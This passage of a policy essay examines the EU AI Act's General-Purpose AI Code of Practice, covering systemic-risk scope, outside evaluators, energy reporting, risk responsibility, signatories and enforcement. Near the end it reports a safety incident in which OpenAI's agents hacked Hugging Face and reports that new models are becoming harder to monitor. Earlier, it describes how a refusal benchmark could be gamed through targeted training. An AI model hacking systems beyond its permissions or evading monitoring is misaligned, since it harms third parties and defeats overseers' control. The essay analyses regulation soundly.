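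Only a very capable model could give a terrorist much help with a biological weapon, so that counts as a systemic risk under either reading. But a much weaker model can mark down CVs with foreign names, so under the narrow reading this kind of bias isn't a systemic risk. That holds even if thousands of employers use hiring tools built on the same model and reject the same people.

The lead negotiators of the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to object. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports their argument that a risk can also be systemic because so many people use a model. CDT adds that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination in discussing these risks, and that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts threats to privacy and the environment as systemic. The chairs' reading has some support in the word "specific"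 but is hard to reconcile with the preamble.

Removing a risk from the fixed list also weakened other commitments. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups pointed out that outside evaluators would examine only the risks the developer had identified. If a developer had not selected an optional risk, it could also refuse to give information about that risk to companies building on its model. A company making a hiring tool might then learn nothing about how the model treats foreign names, even if it received detailed information about the model's knowledge of explosives.

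The final text partly addresses the objections of the critics, who had wanted discrimination back on the compulsory list. Companies must assess the four fixed risks and also search for others under five broad headings, one of which is fundamental rights. The examples include discrimination, privacy and non-human welfare. The HLEG had deleted its question about animals five years earlier. But each company judges whether such a risk is systemic for its own model, so it can consider discrimination and conclude that it need not assess it further.

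It isn't clear who had it removed. Tech Policy Press treats the change as a signal that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests", but it infers that pressure from the change itself. There is better evidence of general pressure. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version. The threat was public and came before the third draft. A voluntary code is of little use if the largest developers reject it, so the chairs had a strong reason to make concessions. This doesn't show that companies asked for this particular change, and the chairs may have reached their reading of the definition without them.

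In June 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). If true, this would be a serious fault in the process, but it wouldn't show that a consultancy changed any of the five commitments.

### Outside evaluators

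Companies objected in detail to the second draft's rules on outside evaluators, which required companies to give them enough time, engineering help and computing power, along with unrestricted access to their models. They argued that this went far beyond normal practice and proposed alternatives such as bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report faults.

The third draft relaxed the rules by narrowing third-party evaluation and giving companies a grace period until November 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). Industry had already asked for changes in this direction, so its comments quite likely contributed. Outside evaluation before release remained the rule, so companies did not get everything they wanted.

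The final text requires a company to use qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that its model is at least as safe on that risk as a model that has already been through the process. The second is that the company looked early enough but found no suitable evaluators. The code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. This is a more precise test of effort than a promise to involve experts "as appropriate", but a company can still deter evaluators by paying badly or allowing too little time.

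After release, companies must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. These evaluators could find problems that a hurried evaluation before launch missed.

### Indicators and publication

The chairs planned to attach key performance indicators to the code's measures so that both a company and the AI Office could tell whether the company had met its commitments. They wrote in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that indicators should be specific and hard to circumvent, and should avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". They warned in both 2024 drafts that the indicators were unfinished, and the third draft contained no indicators.

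LexisNexis describes this change as a move from prescriptive rules to results, which gives developers more room to decide how to meet the code's aims. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the chairs moved some indicators in the copyright section into the measures, so part of the indicators' content survived.

There is a reasonable case for removing the rest of the indicators. If one had measured the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, a developer could have raised the score by training the model to refuse the exact questions in the test, without making it safer against anyone who rephrased them. AI also changes so fast that a number chosen in 2025 might mean little in 2027. But without indicators, the AI Office has to argue with each company about whether its measures are adequate, and the company knows far more about its own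 model than the Office does.

Outsiders can check even less. CAIDP, a digital policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft's transparency rules required developers to disclose only their contact details and made any meaningful information about data, models and results optional.

On safety, the final text requires two main documents, a framework that describes how a company deals with systemic risks in general and a report on each particular model. Both go to the AI Office. The public gets summaries only if publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. It makes sense to withhold instructions for defeating a safeguard, but the company makes the first decision about what the public needs to know, and it will rarely include a bad result.

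### Energy data and the Ombudsman

The first draft of the code already included energy consumption among the things to document, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Annex XI of the Act requires developers to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption", and allows them to base the figure on the computing resources used if the consumption is unknown.

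In the final form, developers meet the duty by reporting numbers. They give the energy used for training in megawatt-hours. For inference, meaning the everyday running of the model, they give the amount of computation needed for a sample task. This is an imperfect proxy for energy, since electricity use also depends on the chips and the data centre, but it is reasonable because a developer can't know what hardware every customer uses. Industry comments on the third draft had asked the chairs to delete the item on inference, but the chairs kept it.

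If a company can't estimate the energy used for training because a supplier of chips or computing power withholds critical information, it may leave out the figure and state what information it lacks.

Companies may rarely need this exception. A developer that rents 20,000 chips for 2,000 hours, with each chip drawing about 0.7 kilowatts, could estimate its energy use as 20,000 × 2,000 × 0.7 = 28 million kilowatt-hours, or 28,000 megawatt-hours. This figure is rough because cooling would add to it and the chips may not run at full power, but the Act requires only an estimate.

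In July 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, had called on the Commission to correct the exception when it assessed the code. The Commission approved the code as adequate a few days later without changing it. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman that the exception violated the Act and made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

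The Commission said in its defence that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. Lagodinsky also wanted the Commission to approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026), she asked the Commission to address the energy rules and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code.

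The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to do more, as she had in her inquiry into the standards bodies (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). She can't rewrite the code or order anyone else to, so the exception stands until someone revises the text.

The Commission can do more than its defence suggests. The chairs wrote in the preamble to the second draft that the AI Office may encourage updates to the code. The Commission has also paid for a study of how to measure AI's energy use and consulted companies about it. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study should support a measurement framework and perhaps an energy label. An agreed method would remove the best excuse for leaving the energy figure out.

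### Commitment 8: who is responsible for risk

Several commitments became much more precise. The first draft had a general measure on reporting serious incidents. The final text sets deadlines for a first report, so the AI Office can check whether it arrived on time. The deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as serious damage to someone's health.

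Responsibility for risk inside a company developed in the same way. It began as a measure headed "Systemic risk ownership", became "Systemic risk responsibility allocation" in the second draft, and is now Commitment 8. A developer has to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, usually as a committee of the board.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks from day to day. This falls to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research.
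- **Support and monitoring:** helping those executives and checking on them.
- **Assurance:** telling the board, from an independent position, whether the whole process works.

Under the code, a company can be presumed to meet the measure if, among other conditions, whoever monitors the risks doesn't also run the business activities that produce them. A company that put its head of product in charge of monitoring the risks of new products would not meet this condition, since the same person would profit from a fast release and decide whether it was safe. An inspector could find this problem by looking at an organisation chart.

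In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. The report examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules, and compares them with good practice in other industries where mistakes can kill people. It makes recommendations based on this analysis.

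| Part of Commitment 8 | What the code requires | What the 2026 report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 8.1, responsibilities | Define and assign the four responsibilities, and describe this in the company's framework | A full legal analysis, priorities and a detailed checklist |
| Measure 8.2, resources | Give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power | A shorter legal analysis and priorities |
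| Measure 8.3, risk culture | Promote a healthy attitude to risk, so that staff take a reasoned and balanced approach | A shorter legal analysis and priorities |

The checklist adds detail to a commitment in the code, but the code's wording stays in force. A company that signs the code commits itself to the four responsibilities, whereas the report recommends ways to carry them out. The recommendations take account of proportionality, the principle that a rule shouldn't demand more than its purpose needs, so a developer with 50 employees may not need the same committees as Google.

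Only the first measure has a checklist, because the report finds the greatest need for clarification there. This is understandable, since that measure has the most complicated structure, but it is also the easiest to satisfy on paper. A company could name a suitable person for each of the four roles and tick every item, yet give its head of monitoring only two assistants and no computing power for tests. Measure 8.2 forbids this, but "appropriate resources" are harder to verify than a name on a chart, and it is harder still for an outsider to tell whether employees feel free to object to a release.

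### Who signed

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, but no Chinese developer. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

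Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A few months earlier, the Act's negotiators had complained that the third draft fell short of the Act. Both complaints could be partly right, since a code can add detailed procedures for some risks while leaving others to the company's judgement. Meta must still comply with the Act, but the AI Office can't hold it to the code's more specific commitments.

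The code for general-purpose AI is sometimes confused with a later code on transparency, which covers matters such as labelling AI-generated images. The "more than 180 organizations" in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed the later code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Shortly before these powers took effect, OpenAI set out how its safety work fitted the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

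The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They have to assess frontier models from several companies, each with far more engineers who know its models. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and funding of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

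The Commission has since prepared for long investigations. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would help a small team that can't pursue every case at once, but it wouldn't make the team work faster.

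In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessments and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies have signed the code, so the Commission can compare their answers with what they promised.

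The same newsletter reports an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the developers' own declarations. Under the Act, for example, a developer must notify the Commission when its model passes the computing threshold for systemic risk. A company that understated the computing power it used could avoid the code's safety commitments without breaking them, and the AI Office would need its own estimate to notice.
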